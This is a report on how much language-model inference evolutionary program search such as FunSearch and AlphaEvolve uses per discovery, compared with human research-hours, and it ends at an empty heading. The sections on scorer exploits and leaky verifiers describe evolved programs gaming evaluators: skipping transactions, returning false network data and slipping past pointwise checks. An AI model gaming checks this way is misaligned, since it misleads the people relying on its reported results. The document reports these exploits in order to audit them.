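# How much inference language-model-guided evolutionary search uses per discovery, and what that is worth in human research-hours

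## How the search works and what has to be measured

Language-model-guided evolutionary search finds computer programs by trial and selection. A large language model rewrites programs from a stored collection, separate code called the evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the programs with better scores go into later requests to the model. At the end, the user takes the best program or what it produces, such as a packing of shapes, a schedule, or a faster way to multiply matrices. Genetic programming has evolved programs by mutation for decades, but its users had to write the mutation rules by hand for each kind of problem, and the language model now replaces those rules.

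Two systems from Google DeepMind made the method prominent. The first was FunSearch, in 2023. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used it to make the largest improvement in 20 years to a much-studied lower bound in combinatorics, as they report in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger successor, also called AlphaEvolve, which found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The best general method had needed 49 since 1969. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, as Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*. To judge whether the model use behind each such result is high or low, one needs to know how much human work the same result would have taken.

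### One cycle of the loop

One of FunSearch's first successes was on the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of vectors with n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three vectors add up to zero modulo 3. The task is to find the largest cap set for a given n. Mathematicians knew the exact maximum only up to n = 6. For n = 8, the largest known cap set had 496 vectors, and FunSearch found one with 512.

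Before the loop starts, the user supplies an evaluator and a starting program. Here the evaluator checks that a set obeys the rule and returns its size. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote most of the program themselves, as a fixed skeleton that goes through the vectors in order of priority and adds each one to the set if it does not break the rule. The search could change only the short function that assigns the priorities, which initially returned zero for every vector.

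1. The system draws two programs from its database, with a preference for high scores and short code.
2. It builds a prompt from them. The weaker program appears as version 0 and the stronger as version 1, and below them stands the empty heading of a version 2. Two programs worked better than one, and further ones added little.
3. The model writes the body of version 2. FunSearch takes four answers to each prompt.
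4. The evaluator runs each answer, with a limit of 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory in the cap set case. Programs that crash, overrun or produce an invalid set drop out.
5. The remaining programs enter the database with their scores, and later prompts can draw on them.

AlphaEvolve runs a more elaborate version of the same cycle. Its prompts can include the scores and outputs of earlier programs, written advice, equations and whole research papers. The model usually answers with a list of passages to replace and the new text for each, so it doesn't have to reproduce a file of several hundred lines. Novikov and colleagues used two models together, Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones. The evaluator can work in stages, running the tests that need the most computation only on programs that pass the lighter ones. Some set-ups also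 ask a model to grade qualities such as simplicity, or to improve the instructions in the prompt. Those calls use inference without producing a candidate program, so counting programs leaves them out.

### Why the programs live on islands

A search that uses a single population can get stuck when most of its programs are variations on an idea that can't be improved further. FunSearch therefore divides its programs among ten islands, separate populations that start from the same program and evolve separately. Both programs in a prompt come from the same island, and the model's answers go back to it. Every four hours, the system ranks the islands by their best program, empties the bottom five, and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This gives the better islands more search time and keeps a stuck island from holding up the rest.

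Selection within an island follows a formula. The system groups programs that score identically on every test input into clusters, and picks cluster i, with overall score x_i, with probability

p_i = exp(x_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(x_j / τ), where τ = 0.1 × (1 − (n mod 30,000) / 30,000)

and n is the number of programs on the island. A small τ gives the top clusters nearly all the draws. Selection thus becomes greedier as the island fills, until n reaches 30,000 and τ jumps back to 0.1.

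There is little direct evidence that islands help. On a problem related to cap sets, Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the full system and a single-island version five times each. The full system found the complete solution in two runs and the single-island version in none. That difference could easily be luck, although the full system also came closer on average. AlphaEvolve keeps the islands and combines them with ideas from MAP-Elites, an older algorithm that preserves the best program of each of many types.

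### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues give a comparison of the two systems, which comes down to this:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | a single function | an entire code file |
| Length of the evolved code | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Evaluation | at most 20 minutes on one CPU | hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
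| Model samples used | millions | thousands are enough |
| Language models | small; larger ones brought no benefit | the strongest models help |
| Contents of the prompt | earlier solutions only | rich context and feedback |
| Goals | one metric | several metrics at once |

The row on samples shows a roughly thousandfold drop between 2023 and 2025, but the cost of a discovery did not necessarily fall as much, because the cost of each sample also changed. A FunSearch prompt held two functions of perhaps 20 lines each, while an AlphaEvolve prompt can hold long programs and background papers, and a stronger model costs more per word. The figures are also typical orders of magnitude from the systems' own developers, not counts on a shared problem. The FunSearch figure is firmer because Romera-Paredes and colleagues report about two million programs for one of their record constructions.

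The inference counted for a discovery also has to include the samples that led nowhere. AlphaEvolve got from its starting code to its matrix multiplication program through 15 successive mutations. If a search draws thousands of samples, nearly all of its inference goes into programs outside that sequence.

### Search mode

A call to a language model is slow and expensive compared with checking one graph or one arrangement of points. If each call produced a program that built a single object, ordinary numerical search could often win by trying vastly more objects. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and describes a way around this, called search mode, in which the evolved programs are themselves search procedures. The evaluator gives each program the best construction so far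 and a time limit, say 100 seconds, and scores the program by the best construction it finds in that time. One model call can therefore lead to millions of constructions being tried.

The procedures tend to specialise as the search goes on. The early successful ones make large improvements to a poor construction, while later ones refine a construction that is already good, and the final object often comes from running several of them in succession. In generalizer mode, the alternative, the program has to work for every problem size n, and the evaluator scores it over a range of sizes. This is harder, but it can yield a pattern that mathematicians can study and prove things about. Finding a general pattern would take people a different amount of time from finding a single record number.

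Search mode also shifts work from the model to ordinary processors, so counting model use leaves out that work. Each evaluation has a fixed time limit, as Georgiev and colleagues point out, so total processor time rises in direct proportion to the number of model calls. If each evaluation takes 100 seconds on one processor, a thousand calls require about 28 processor-hours. At 1,000 seconds, the example Novikov and colleagues give, they require about 278 processor-hours.

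### Which problems qualify

The method only works on problems where candidate solutions can be scored automatically. These include much of combinatorics and geometry, scheduling, chip design and code tuning, but not work that depends on experiments done by hand. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the models, the program database and the prompt sampler as the core components that the service provides. The evaluator, which does the scoring, is not on that list and has to be designed separately.

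The search proceeds by small improvements, so it needs a score that measures partial success, not only whether a candidate is right or wrong. Romera-Paredes and colleagues exclude theorem proving because there is no clear way to score a partial proof. A logic puzzle with many conditions is suitable because a program can count how many a candidate satisfies. Smooth scores help further. On a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues found that a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than one based on the number of touching cylinders. They also saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps in its evaluators, such as code that checked a condition at separate points rather than everywhere. A scorer exploit is a program that earns a high score this way without doing the task.

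Even on a suitable problem, the search usually proves a bound in only one direction. A cap set of 512 vectors proves that the maximum is at least 512, but constructing more sets cannot prove an upper bound. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve best at finding results that were within reach of standard ideas but that nobody had spent the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. A conversion rate from inference to human research-hours based on such cases therefore applies to laborious, checkable work and should not be used for research in general.

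### Tokens, proposals and runs

A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Input tokens make up the prompt, and output tokens make up the answer. Some models also produce reasoning tokens, which are the intermediate work they write before answering. The three types need to be counted separately because their prices and quantities differ. In *TurboEvolve* (2026), a search that evaluated 800 programs used 3.63 million input tokens and 0.39 million output tokens, or about nine input tokens for each output token.

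A proposal is one candidate program produced by the search. Researchers usually state the size of a search in proposals, which is convenient but misleading because the number of tokens per proposal varies. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) replayed 600 logged searches across three methods and five tasks. One proposal took 1.3 to 1.8 model calls on average, because the systems repeat some calls and make others to guide the search. It used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and the task. Prompts also grow during a search, so later proposals use more tokens than early ones.

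A run is one search from one starting point, continued for a set number of proposals. Oved and colleagues gave each run 200 iterations. A FunSearch run includes all ten of its islands, because the islands exchange programs.

Independent sampling is the natural control. The model writes programs from the task description, without feedback from earlier attempts, and the user keeps the best one. A later section covers whether evolutionary search beats independent sampling with the same number of tokens.

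### The conversion factor

The quantity to estimate is

K = T / (s × H)

T is the average number of tokens per run, including failed runs. The success rate s is the share of runs that reach the result counted as a discovery. H is the number of research-hours people would need to reach the same result, where a research-hour is one hour of work by a person qualified to attempt the problem.

N runs use N × T tokens and produce s × N discoveries, so the inference per discovery is T / s tokens. Dividing by H gives K, in tokens per research-hour. Suppose a run uses 200 million tokens, one run in ten succeeds, and people would need 400 hours to make the same discovery. The inference per discovery is then 2 billion tokens, and K is 5 million tokens per research-hour. A lower K means the search uses less inference for each research-hour it replaces. If T is measured in dollars, K is in dollars per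 research-hour and can be compared with a researcher's salary. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the cost of one FunSearch experiment at roughly $800 to $1,400.

Errors in the three terms multiply. If each term is off by a factor of two and all three errors push K in the same direction, K is off by a factor of eight. T and s also depend on each other, because a longer run uses more inference and has more chances to succeed, so both have to come from the same set of runs.

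K leaves out the human work that goes into the search. Preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve took Georgiev and colleagues up to a few hours on average, and results were much better when an expert in the problem wrote the prompt. A few hours hardly matter compared with 400 hours of human research, but they would matter compared with ten.

K is also an average over discoveries already made. The next discovery or improvement may take more inference, and the same ratio calculated for it alone is the marginal conversion factor. The following sections first define what counts as a discovery, because s and H can't be measured without that definition, and then cover T, s and H in order.

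## Deciding what counts as one discovery

The number of tokens used per discovery depends on what counts as a discovery, so the definition has to be settled before calculating it. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Suppose there were exactly 50 problems and each search used 200 million tokens (an invented figure), or 10 billion in all. If only improvements count, the searches made 10 discoveries at 1 billion tokens each. If matches count as well, they made about 47 at roughly 210 million tokens each, almost a fivefold difference.

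Even the published shares are hard to determine. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, a critical review, the computer scientist Davis (2025) puts the number of improved problems at 13, which is 20% of 65 problems but 26% of 50. DeepMind had then published only those 13 problem statements, so nobody outside could check the count. In their later study, Georgiev and colleagues listed all 67 of their problems, including some they tried only briefly and some where AlphaEvolve did worse than the literature. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 and improved on it in several.

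A search can match a known record, improve a record, find a construction that works for all sizes, or make an engineered system run better. These kinds of results represent very different amounts of human work.

### Matching a record

Matching a record adds nothing to what people know, but it is still a useful test of a system because the target is clear and known to be reachable. Novikov and colleagues note that many of the constructions AlphaEvolve matched are probably the best possible. The share of problems improved therefore depends on which problems are chosen as well as on how good the search is.

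Matching a known result is also easier than finding a new one, because the user knows that there is something to find. Georgiev and colleagues saw how much this helps in their work on Nikodym sets. These are sets of points in a finite grid with q points along each side, where q is a prime or a power of a prime. Every point of the grid must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible. In two dimensions, when q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) of the q² points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q log q points, which is far fewer when q is large. When the researchers told it that q^(3/2) was possible, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and it eventually reached the full amount. Nobody can give such a hint in a search for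 a new record, so the number of tokens used to match old records probably understates the number needed to set new ones.

The language model's training data may also have included the record. On the related problem of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional construction was nearly the same as a published one. Georgiev and colleagues had not supplied that publication, but the model may have been trained on it.

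### Improving a record

An improved record is new knowledge, but the improvement can be tiny, and a count of improved problems gives small and large improvements equal weight. Erdős's minimum overlap problem is, roughly, to find how evenly one can spread the differences between two halves of the numbers from 1 to 2n. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound on the constant in this problem from 0.380926 to 0.380924, about five parts in a million. In a problem about packing hexagons, it shortened the side of the outer hexagon from 4.000 to 3.942, about 1.5%.

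The size of a step is a poor guide to the work behind it, since a small step on a well-studied problem can be harder than a large step on a neglected one. Davis discusses the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known arrangement from 592 spheres to 593, while the proved upper limit is 868. This closes 0.36% of the gap, and Davis points out that mathematicians have at times been excited by much smaller gains. But he suspects that two earlier papers that reached 592 are worth more, because they used general methods that could help with other problems. He says that he is not a mathematician and had not yet heard from experts. His point affects the conversion factor because people working on the record might also have produced a method, so their hours would have gone toward both.

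Georgiev and colleagues beat a published bound on an autocorrelation inequality for a few dollars of model use. If a list counts such a result equally with one that took specialists months, its average cost per discovery will be low and a poor guide to what the harder results cost.

Counting records can also lead to double counting. A search can lower the same bound ten times before it stops, setting a new record each time. Counting only the final value makes more sense, since a person working on the problem would reach intermediate values too.

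### Constructions for every size

The three-dimensional Nikodym problem went very differently from the minimum overlap problem. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve produced a rule for removing certain surfaces from the grid, and numerical results suggested that about q³ − 8q² points were enough to form a Nikodym set. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, then extended the rule and argued, without a full proof, that about q³ − 2q² log q points were enough.

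Terence Tao, one of the researchers on the 67-problem study, took it from there. As Tao (2025), in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, recounts, a human reading of the argument showed that choosing points at random gives the same bound with a rigorous proof. It also suggested removing random quadratic surfaces instead of the original ones. After several failed attempts, this led to a theorem for every dimension d of at least 3 and every odd q. The new sets have at most

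q^d − ((d − 2)/log 2 + 1 + o(1)) × q^(d−1) × log q

points, where log is the natural logarithm and o(1) stands for a term that shrinks to zero as q grows. In three dimensions, they leave out about 2.44 q² log q points, compared with 2 q² log q for the random choice.

AlphaEvolve's own construction was not a record by this standard. It leaves out 8q² points, which is fewer than 2q² log q once q exceeds about 55. But Tao calls the computer explorations instrumental in finding the theorem, although people wrote the whole proof. Dividing AlphaEvolve's tokens by the hours a mathematician would need for the entire theorem would credit the search with Tao's and Deep Think's work, and make K too low.

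A result that holds for all sizes can still be a small advance. For three-dimensional Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most ¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛ points, for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The earlier bound had the same first two terms and a less precise remainder. However, software also did the later steps. Deep Think proved the formula, and AlphaProof, another Google system, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check line by line.

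A single finite object can also lead to a general theorem. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, give an example from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Proofs that a problem is hard to approximate often depend on a gadget, a small structure that translates pieces of one problem into pieces of another. AlphaEvolve found a 19-node gadget for the problem of dividing a network into four parts so that as many links as possible run between the parts. With this gadget, the existing proof shows that approximating the best division to within a factor of 0.987 is intractable in general, where the previous figure was 0.9883. People had already built the proof framework that turns the gadget into a theorem about all networks, so the research-hours in the ratio should cover finding the gadget, not inventing the framework.

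### Engineering gains

Google has used AlphaEvolve for engineering tasks including data-centre scheduling, circuit design and speeding up the code that trains language models. Davis lists the reported gains as 0.7% in the use of computing resources, 1% in Gemini's training time, and speed-ups of 32% and 15% in other computations.

These components have no published record to beat, so a new version is compared with the code that was running before. A 32% speed-up means more over code that engineers had tuned for months than over a first draft. Timings also vary from run to run, so someone has to decide in advance how large a gain counts as a discovery. K compares inference only with the engineering time needed to find the gain. It leaves out the money saved, although Google runs these components constantly and a 1% saving could be worth far more than that time.

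### The 4 × 4 matrix result

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix is also a 2 × 2 arrangement of smaller matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. The same nesting works for larger matrices, so reducing 49 to 48 slows the growth of the work for n × n matrices from n^2.807 to n^2.792.

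Novikov and colleagues present AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication algorithm as the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in 56 years. The claim covers only methods that work with ordinary numbers and can be nested to multiply larger matrices. They acknowledge in a footnote that algorithms with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but those can't be nested. There was also an algorithm with 47, but it works only when the arithmetic is limited to 0 and 1.

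Even there AlphaEvolve may not have been first. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, credit Igor Kaporin with a 48-multiplication algorithm for complex matrices in 2024, the year before the AlphaEvolve white paper. The two algorithms are distinct, because AlphaEvolve's can be rewritten using only rational numbers, while Moran and colleagues prove that Kaporin's cannot be rewritten even using real numbers. AlphaEvolve therefore found a new algorithm, but if the record is judged by the number of multiplications, it seems only to have matched it.

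The algorithm also needed more work before it was of much use for real matrices. Davis objected that it used complex numbers, and that multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the true count for real matrices could be anywhere from 50 to 144. Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) answered this objection in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They found a change of coordinates that gives AlphaEvolve's algorithm rational coefficients and still uses 48 multiplications. They, too, mention an earlier announcement of a similar result.

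Later work has improved the algorithm without reducing the number of multiplications. The algorithm in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) still uses 48. In *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026), none of 400 training runs from random starting points found an algorithm with 47. This is weak evidence that 47 is hard to reach, but no evidence that it is impossible.

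The number of discoveries in the matrix work is also unclear. Novikov and colleagues list 14 matrix sizes for which AlphaEvolve reduced the number of multiplications. One is a 4 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 8 matrix, where the count fell from 98 to 96. But a 4 × 8 matrix is two 4 × 4 matrices side by side, so using AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices twice gives the same 96. That leaves at most 13 separate results. The evaluator also scored each program on a set of sizes, so there may be no clean way to divide the inference among them.

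DeepMind does not appear to have published how much inference AlphaEvolve used to find the 48-multiplication algorithm. The white paper reports the 15 mutations that led to the program and says generally that thousands of samples are enough, but it gives no token count for this result. In June 2025, Davis asked the team to publish the computing resources, human time and number of attempts for its failures as well as its successes. Without those figures, nobody outside DeepMind can calculate K for AlphaEvolve's best-known result.

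### Scorer exploits

A scorer exploit is not a result, however high its score. Oved and colleagues at IBM found a clear case in a scheduling task. The programs had to order the transactions in each of three 100-transaction workloads to finish as early as possible, and the score was 1,000,000 / (1 + total time). *Evolution or Illusion?*, a companion paper (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), explains that the evaluator checked schedules for repeated transactions but not for missing ones.

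AdaEvolve, one of the three search methods in the study, produced a program that scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each of three workloads. It took 46 units of time and scored 21,277. The best program that scheduled every transaction took 227 units and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve's result was 5.06 times as good as independent sampling's with the same number of tokens. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the ratio fell to 1.02.

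A score five times higher than any other makes people suspicious. Another method, OpenEvolve, produced an exploit that would be much easier to miss. Its best program completed two workloads and dropped about 45 transactions from the third. It scored 4,973, which looks like an ordinary discovery because it is 13% above the best legitimate program.

Selection makes the problem worse because later prompts also draw on the exploits. In the worst run, the 69 best programs all used the same exploit. Even a rare exploit can become the reported result, because users report the best program from all their runs. In this task, 3 of 120 runs (2.5%) ended with an exploit as their best program. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 40 independent runs ends this way is about 64%.

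To remove the exploits, Oved and colleagues reran programs and counted the transactions directly. They went through each run in order and rechecked a program only if it scored higher than the best program that had already passed. This took about six checks per run instead of 200. They applied the same rule to the programs from independent sampling.

Rerunning a program doesn't catch every false result. In a task about sending data between cloud regions at the lowest cost, the evaluator calculated the cost from network data that the program returned. Some programs returned false data, and every rerun gave the same false cost. Only comparing the returned data with the original network exposed them. The audit found no exploits in two other tasks, packing circles and placing points in a triangle, where the evaluators checked the output fully.

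Evaluators for mathematical problems can also have loopholes. Georgiev and colleagues describe leaky verifiers that check a condition only at separate points, so a function that must never be negative can dip below zero between two of the points and still pass. Other loopholes in their study arose because evaluators relied on cheap language models, whose answers were sometimes wrong. The matrix search avoided the numerical version of this problem by rounding every entry to an integer or half-integer, which allows an exact check of the algorithm. AlphaEvolve had made Nagda and colleagues' verification code 10,000 times faster, so they rechecked the final gadgets with the original, slower version.

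### A test for counting a result

These cases suggest five conditions for counting a result as one discovery.

1. The researchers write down the problem, the value to beat and the kind of result before the search starts. For an engineering gain, they also name the workload and the smallest improvement that counts.
2. A separate checker, which the search could neither use nor change, confirms the result against the original problem and covers the whole task.
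3. A literature search and at least one specialist find no earlier result that is as good.
4. The result does not follow by a simple step from another one on the list, and successive improvements to one bound in the same search count once.
5. The search's own output meets the target. If people or other systems had to finish the work, their hours and tokens go into the account as well.

Checking the third condition takes a specialist. AlphaEvolve also found a two-dimensional Nikodym construction that looked new until the mathematician Ferdinand Ihringer pointed out that it was a special case of a known one. The 4 × 4 result fails the same condition if the target was 48 multiplications and Kaporin's algorithm came first. It meets the condition if the target was an algorithm with 48 multiplications that also works with rational numbers, but then the account should include the work of Dumas and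 colleagues. The three-dimensional Nikodym theorem can count only as a joint result.

Matched records fail the third condition by definition. A separate total of them is useful for measuring how reliably a system reaches a known target. Adding them to the new results would make the inference used per discovery appear lower without adding any discoveries.

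## Counting the inference in one run

We can estimate T, the number of tokens used in one run, by multiplying the reported number of programs by a token rate that fits the system. The searches that Oved and colleagues studied at IBM used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per proposed program, a 2026 AlphaEvolve run used about 133,000, and FunSearch probably used fewer than 1,000.

### The procedure

The best source is the log of model calls. Providers return token counts with each answer, so T is the sum over all the calls in a run. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) uses the matching sum for money:

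C = Σ_j (p_in × I_j + p_out × O_j)

Here I_j and O_j are the input and output tokens of call j, and p_in and p_out are the prices per input and output token of the model used for that call. The sum includes calls to write candidates, repair failed programs, and write advice for the search.

Without a log, one can still make an estimate in five steps.

1. Find out what the reported number counts. It could be attempts, iterations, or programs that ran. Oved and colleagues drew 8,000 independent samples from Claude Haiku 4.5 for the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle placed so that no three of them form a very small triangle. Only 1,612 of the samples were valid programs. Each attempt took 3,076 tokens, but each valid program took about 15,300.
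2. Multiply by the tokens per proposal of a similar system, preferably one with the same model. The rate should include repeated calls and calls that steer the search.
3. Split the total into fresh input, cached input and output, and multiply each by its price on a stated date. Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed and charges less for. Reasoning tokens normally cost as much as other output. Some providers already include them in the output count, so adding them separately would count them twice.
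4. For the amount of arithmetic, multiply the tokens by twice the number of parameters the model uses for each token. The result is in FLOP (floating-point operations), and the factor of two stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter.
5. Multiply the number of evaluated programs by the average processor time per evaluation, and list this separately.

A model that researchers run on their own hardware has no list price. Romera-Paredes and colleagues instead used the price of renting the hardware for FunSearch. *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) uses the rate that hosting companies charge for a model of the same class.

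### Tokens per proposal

Oved and colleagues logged 40 runs of each method on each task, all with 200 iterations and gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The three methods are OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its own rule for selecting programs; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it runs. The table gives the average number of tokens per proposal, and its last column compares the average across the three methods with one independent sample.

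| Task | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve | Proposal ÷ independent sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling requests to a language model | 16,300 | 15,600 | 26,700 | 4.8 |
| Sending data between cloud regions | 24,900 | 35,900 | 38,600 | 5.8 |
| Scheduling transactions | 32,900 | 37,300 | 32,500 | 7.2 |
| Packing circles | 22,800 | 23,900 | 37,600 | 4.6 |
| Heilbronn problem | 18,000 | 22,300 | 34,100 | 6.0 |

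On the Heilbronn problem, an AdaEvolve proposal used 1.9 times as many tokens as an OpenEvolve proposal, so a comparison with equal numbers of proposals would give AdaEvolve almost twice the inference. The correction would have to differ by task, because on transaction scheduling the two methods used nearly the same number of tokens per proposal.

Prompts grow because they include the program to be edited and some of the stored programs, and both get longer as the search proceeds. If a prompt grew steadily from 5,000 to 35,000 tokens (invented figures), the average would be 20,000, and multiplying the size of the first few prompts by the number of calls would underestimate the input by a factor of four. An independent sample has no stored programs in its prompt and took only 4,100 to 6,000 tokens, a difference that matters when comparing evolutionary search with plain sampling.

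Counting model calls instead of proposals would include the repeated calls and the calls that guide the search, but tokens per call vary almost as much as tokens per proposal. Tokens per call ranged from 12,400 to 28,100, a factor of 2.3 compared with 2.5 for proposals, because later calls have longer prompts too.

The 40 runs for each combination together used between 108 and 309 million tokens. The average was 194 million, or about 4.9 million per run. Multiplying the average of 28,000 tokens per proposal by the nominal 8,000 proposals gives 224 million, which is 15% too high, probably because some iterations ended without a program to count. A logged total is therefore safer to use than a multiplied estimate, even when both come from the same study.

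Oved and colleagues report no dollar figures, but their token counts put limits on the cost. *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* lists gpt-5-mini at $0.25 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 194 million tokens would cost $388 if all of them were output. Reasoning made up roughly a tenth of the tokens, so at least that share was output, and the minimum is about $82 without caching. Each run of 200 iterations therefore cost between about $2 and $10.

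Applying one model's rate of tokens per proposal to another model can by itself introduce an error of a factor of two or more. With Claude Haiku 4.5, AdaEvolve's rate on circle packing was within 3% of the gpt-5-mini figure, but OpenEvolve's was 41% lower. With gemini-2.5-flash, the range widened to between 16,800 and 65,400 tokens per proposal, and reasoning made up a third to two thirds of the total. The largest change was a 2.45-fold rise in tokens per proposal for AdaEvolve on the task of scheduling requests to a language model.

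The proposal is even harder to use as a unit of inference in newer systems. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of each island. The agent keeps one conversation throughout the search and can write and run up to ten experiments before it submits a program. A run submits only 90 programs, but each may take a dozen or more requests to the model. On two tasks, the system matched its competitors' final quality with far fewer evaluated programs but at comparable cost, so its program count alone would make it look much cheaper than it was.

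### A FunSearch run

An admissible set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 that meets certain conditions on pairs and triples. Mathematicians use such sets to build large cap sets in high dimensions. FunSearch looked for a symmetric admissible set of vectors with 15 entries, 10 of them nonzero. The largest possible set has 3,003 vectors, and finding it took about two million programs.

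Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that repeating the run would take two days on 15 A100 GPUs and five CPU servers. Each GPU would run a copy of StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, and each server would run 32 evaluators. They estimate the cost at $800 to $1,400, including the evaluators, and the energy use at 250 to 500 kWh.

The arithmetic is as follows:

- GPUs: 15 × 48 hours = 720 GPU-hours, or 1.3 GPU-seconds per program.
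- Evaluators: 5 × 32 × 48 hours = 7,680 evaluator-hours, or about 14 seconds per program.
- Money: $800 to $1,400 for two million programs, or 0.04 to 0.07 cents each.

These figures are for a run of the right size that did not make the discovery. The successful runs used Codey, a Google model, which found the full set in two of five attempts. StarCoder did not find it in any of its five attempts, although its sets were still large enough to improve the known bound on cap sets. The $800 to $1,400 is a reasonable estimate of the cost of a StarCoder run, but it should not be combined with Codey's success rate.

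Romera-Paredes and colleagues give no token count, but the GPU-hours set an upper limit on it. Processing one token with StarCoder takes about 2 × 15 billion = 30 billion operations. According to Nvidia's specification, an A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so it could process at most 10,400 tokens per second. In 720 hours, or 2.59 million seconds, it could process at most 27 billion tokens, or about 13,500 per program.

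The real number must be far lower, because a GPU that generates text spends much of its time moving data rather than calculating. The prompts allow a rough estimate. Each one contained two short functions and produced four answers, so two million programs required 500,000 prompts. If a function averaged 300 tokens, the input was 500,000 × 600 = 300 million tokens and the output was 2 million × 300 = 600 million. The total of 900 million is 450 tokens per program and a thirtieth of the upper limit. Even if functions were three times as long, the total would be only a tenth of the limit.

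GPU-hours can only set a limit on how many tokens a run used, because the number of tokens per GPU-hour depends on the model, the hardware and how many requests the GPU handles at once. The main experiment in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) made 60,000 calls to Llama 3, with about 1,000 input and 1,500 output tokens each, and took an estimated 18,000 GPU-hours on AMD hardware. That is about 150 million tokens, or 2.3 per GPU-second. At the same rate, FunSearch's 720 GPU-hours would have processed 6 million tokens, or three per program, which is too few to write one.

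### A game-playing run with AlphaEvolve

A token count for AlphaEvolve is now available from one of its developers' own projects. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a method that can play many different games from their rules alone. One search evolved the general method, which decides which sequences of moves to explore. Alongside it, 50 further searches, one for each training game, evolved game-specific advice, such as which moves look promising. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the programs in C++.

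Each run evaluated about 6,400 programs before it found its best general method. It used about 300 million input tokens and 550 million output tokens. At list prices, the bill comes to

300 × $1.50 + 550 × $9.00 = $450 + $4,950 = $5,400,

or 84 cents per program. Li and colleagues made five such runs, which would cost about $27,000 together. The count for each run stops at the point where the best method appeared, so it leaves out any tokens that the search used afterwards.

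The average program in this run took 47,000 input tokens and 86,000 output tokens, whereas TurboEvolve used nine input tokens for each output token. The system rejected any program longer than 100,000 characters, which is perhaps 30,000 tokens, so most of the output must have been something other than finished code. Li and colleagues say the output includes the model's reasoning and repeated attempts to fix programs that did not compile. Output made up 92% of the bill, so a discount on repeated input could have saved at most 8%.

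### Fewer programs, larger bill

| | FunSearch, admissible set | AlphaEvolve, game playing |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | about 2,000,000 | about 6,400 |
| Tokens | at most 27 billion, perhaps 0.9 billion | 0.85 billion |
| Tokens per program | at most 13,500, perhaps 450 | about 133,000 |
| Cost | $800–1,400 | about $5,400 |
| Cost per program | 0.04–0.07 cents | 84 cents |
| What the cost covers | rented GPUs and evaluators | model use only, at list prices |

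The AlphaEvolve run made about 310 times fewer programs than the FunSearch run but cost four to seven times as much, so each program cost 1,200 to 2,100 times as much. If the estimate of 900 million tokens for FunSearch is about right, the two runs used nearly the same number of tokens. AlphaEvolve used them on a small number of long programs and a lot of reasoning, and its model was more expensive.

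The tasks differ too much for this comparison to show that AlphaEvolve is less efficient. FunSearch evolved one short function for one mathematical object, while Li and colleagues evolved a general method together with advice for 50 games. AlphaEvolve might have found the admissible set for much less than $800, and FunSearch could not have been used for the game-playing task in the same form because it was limited to short Python functions.

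### Evaluator computation

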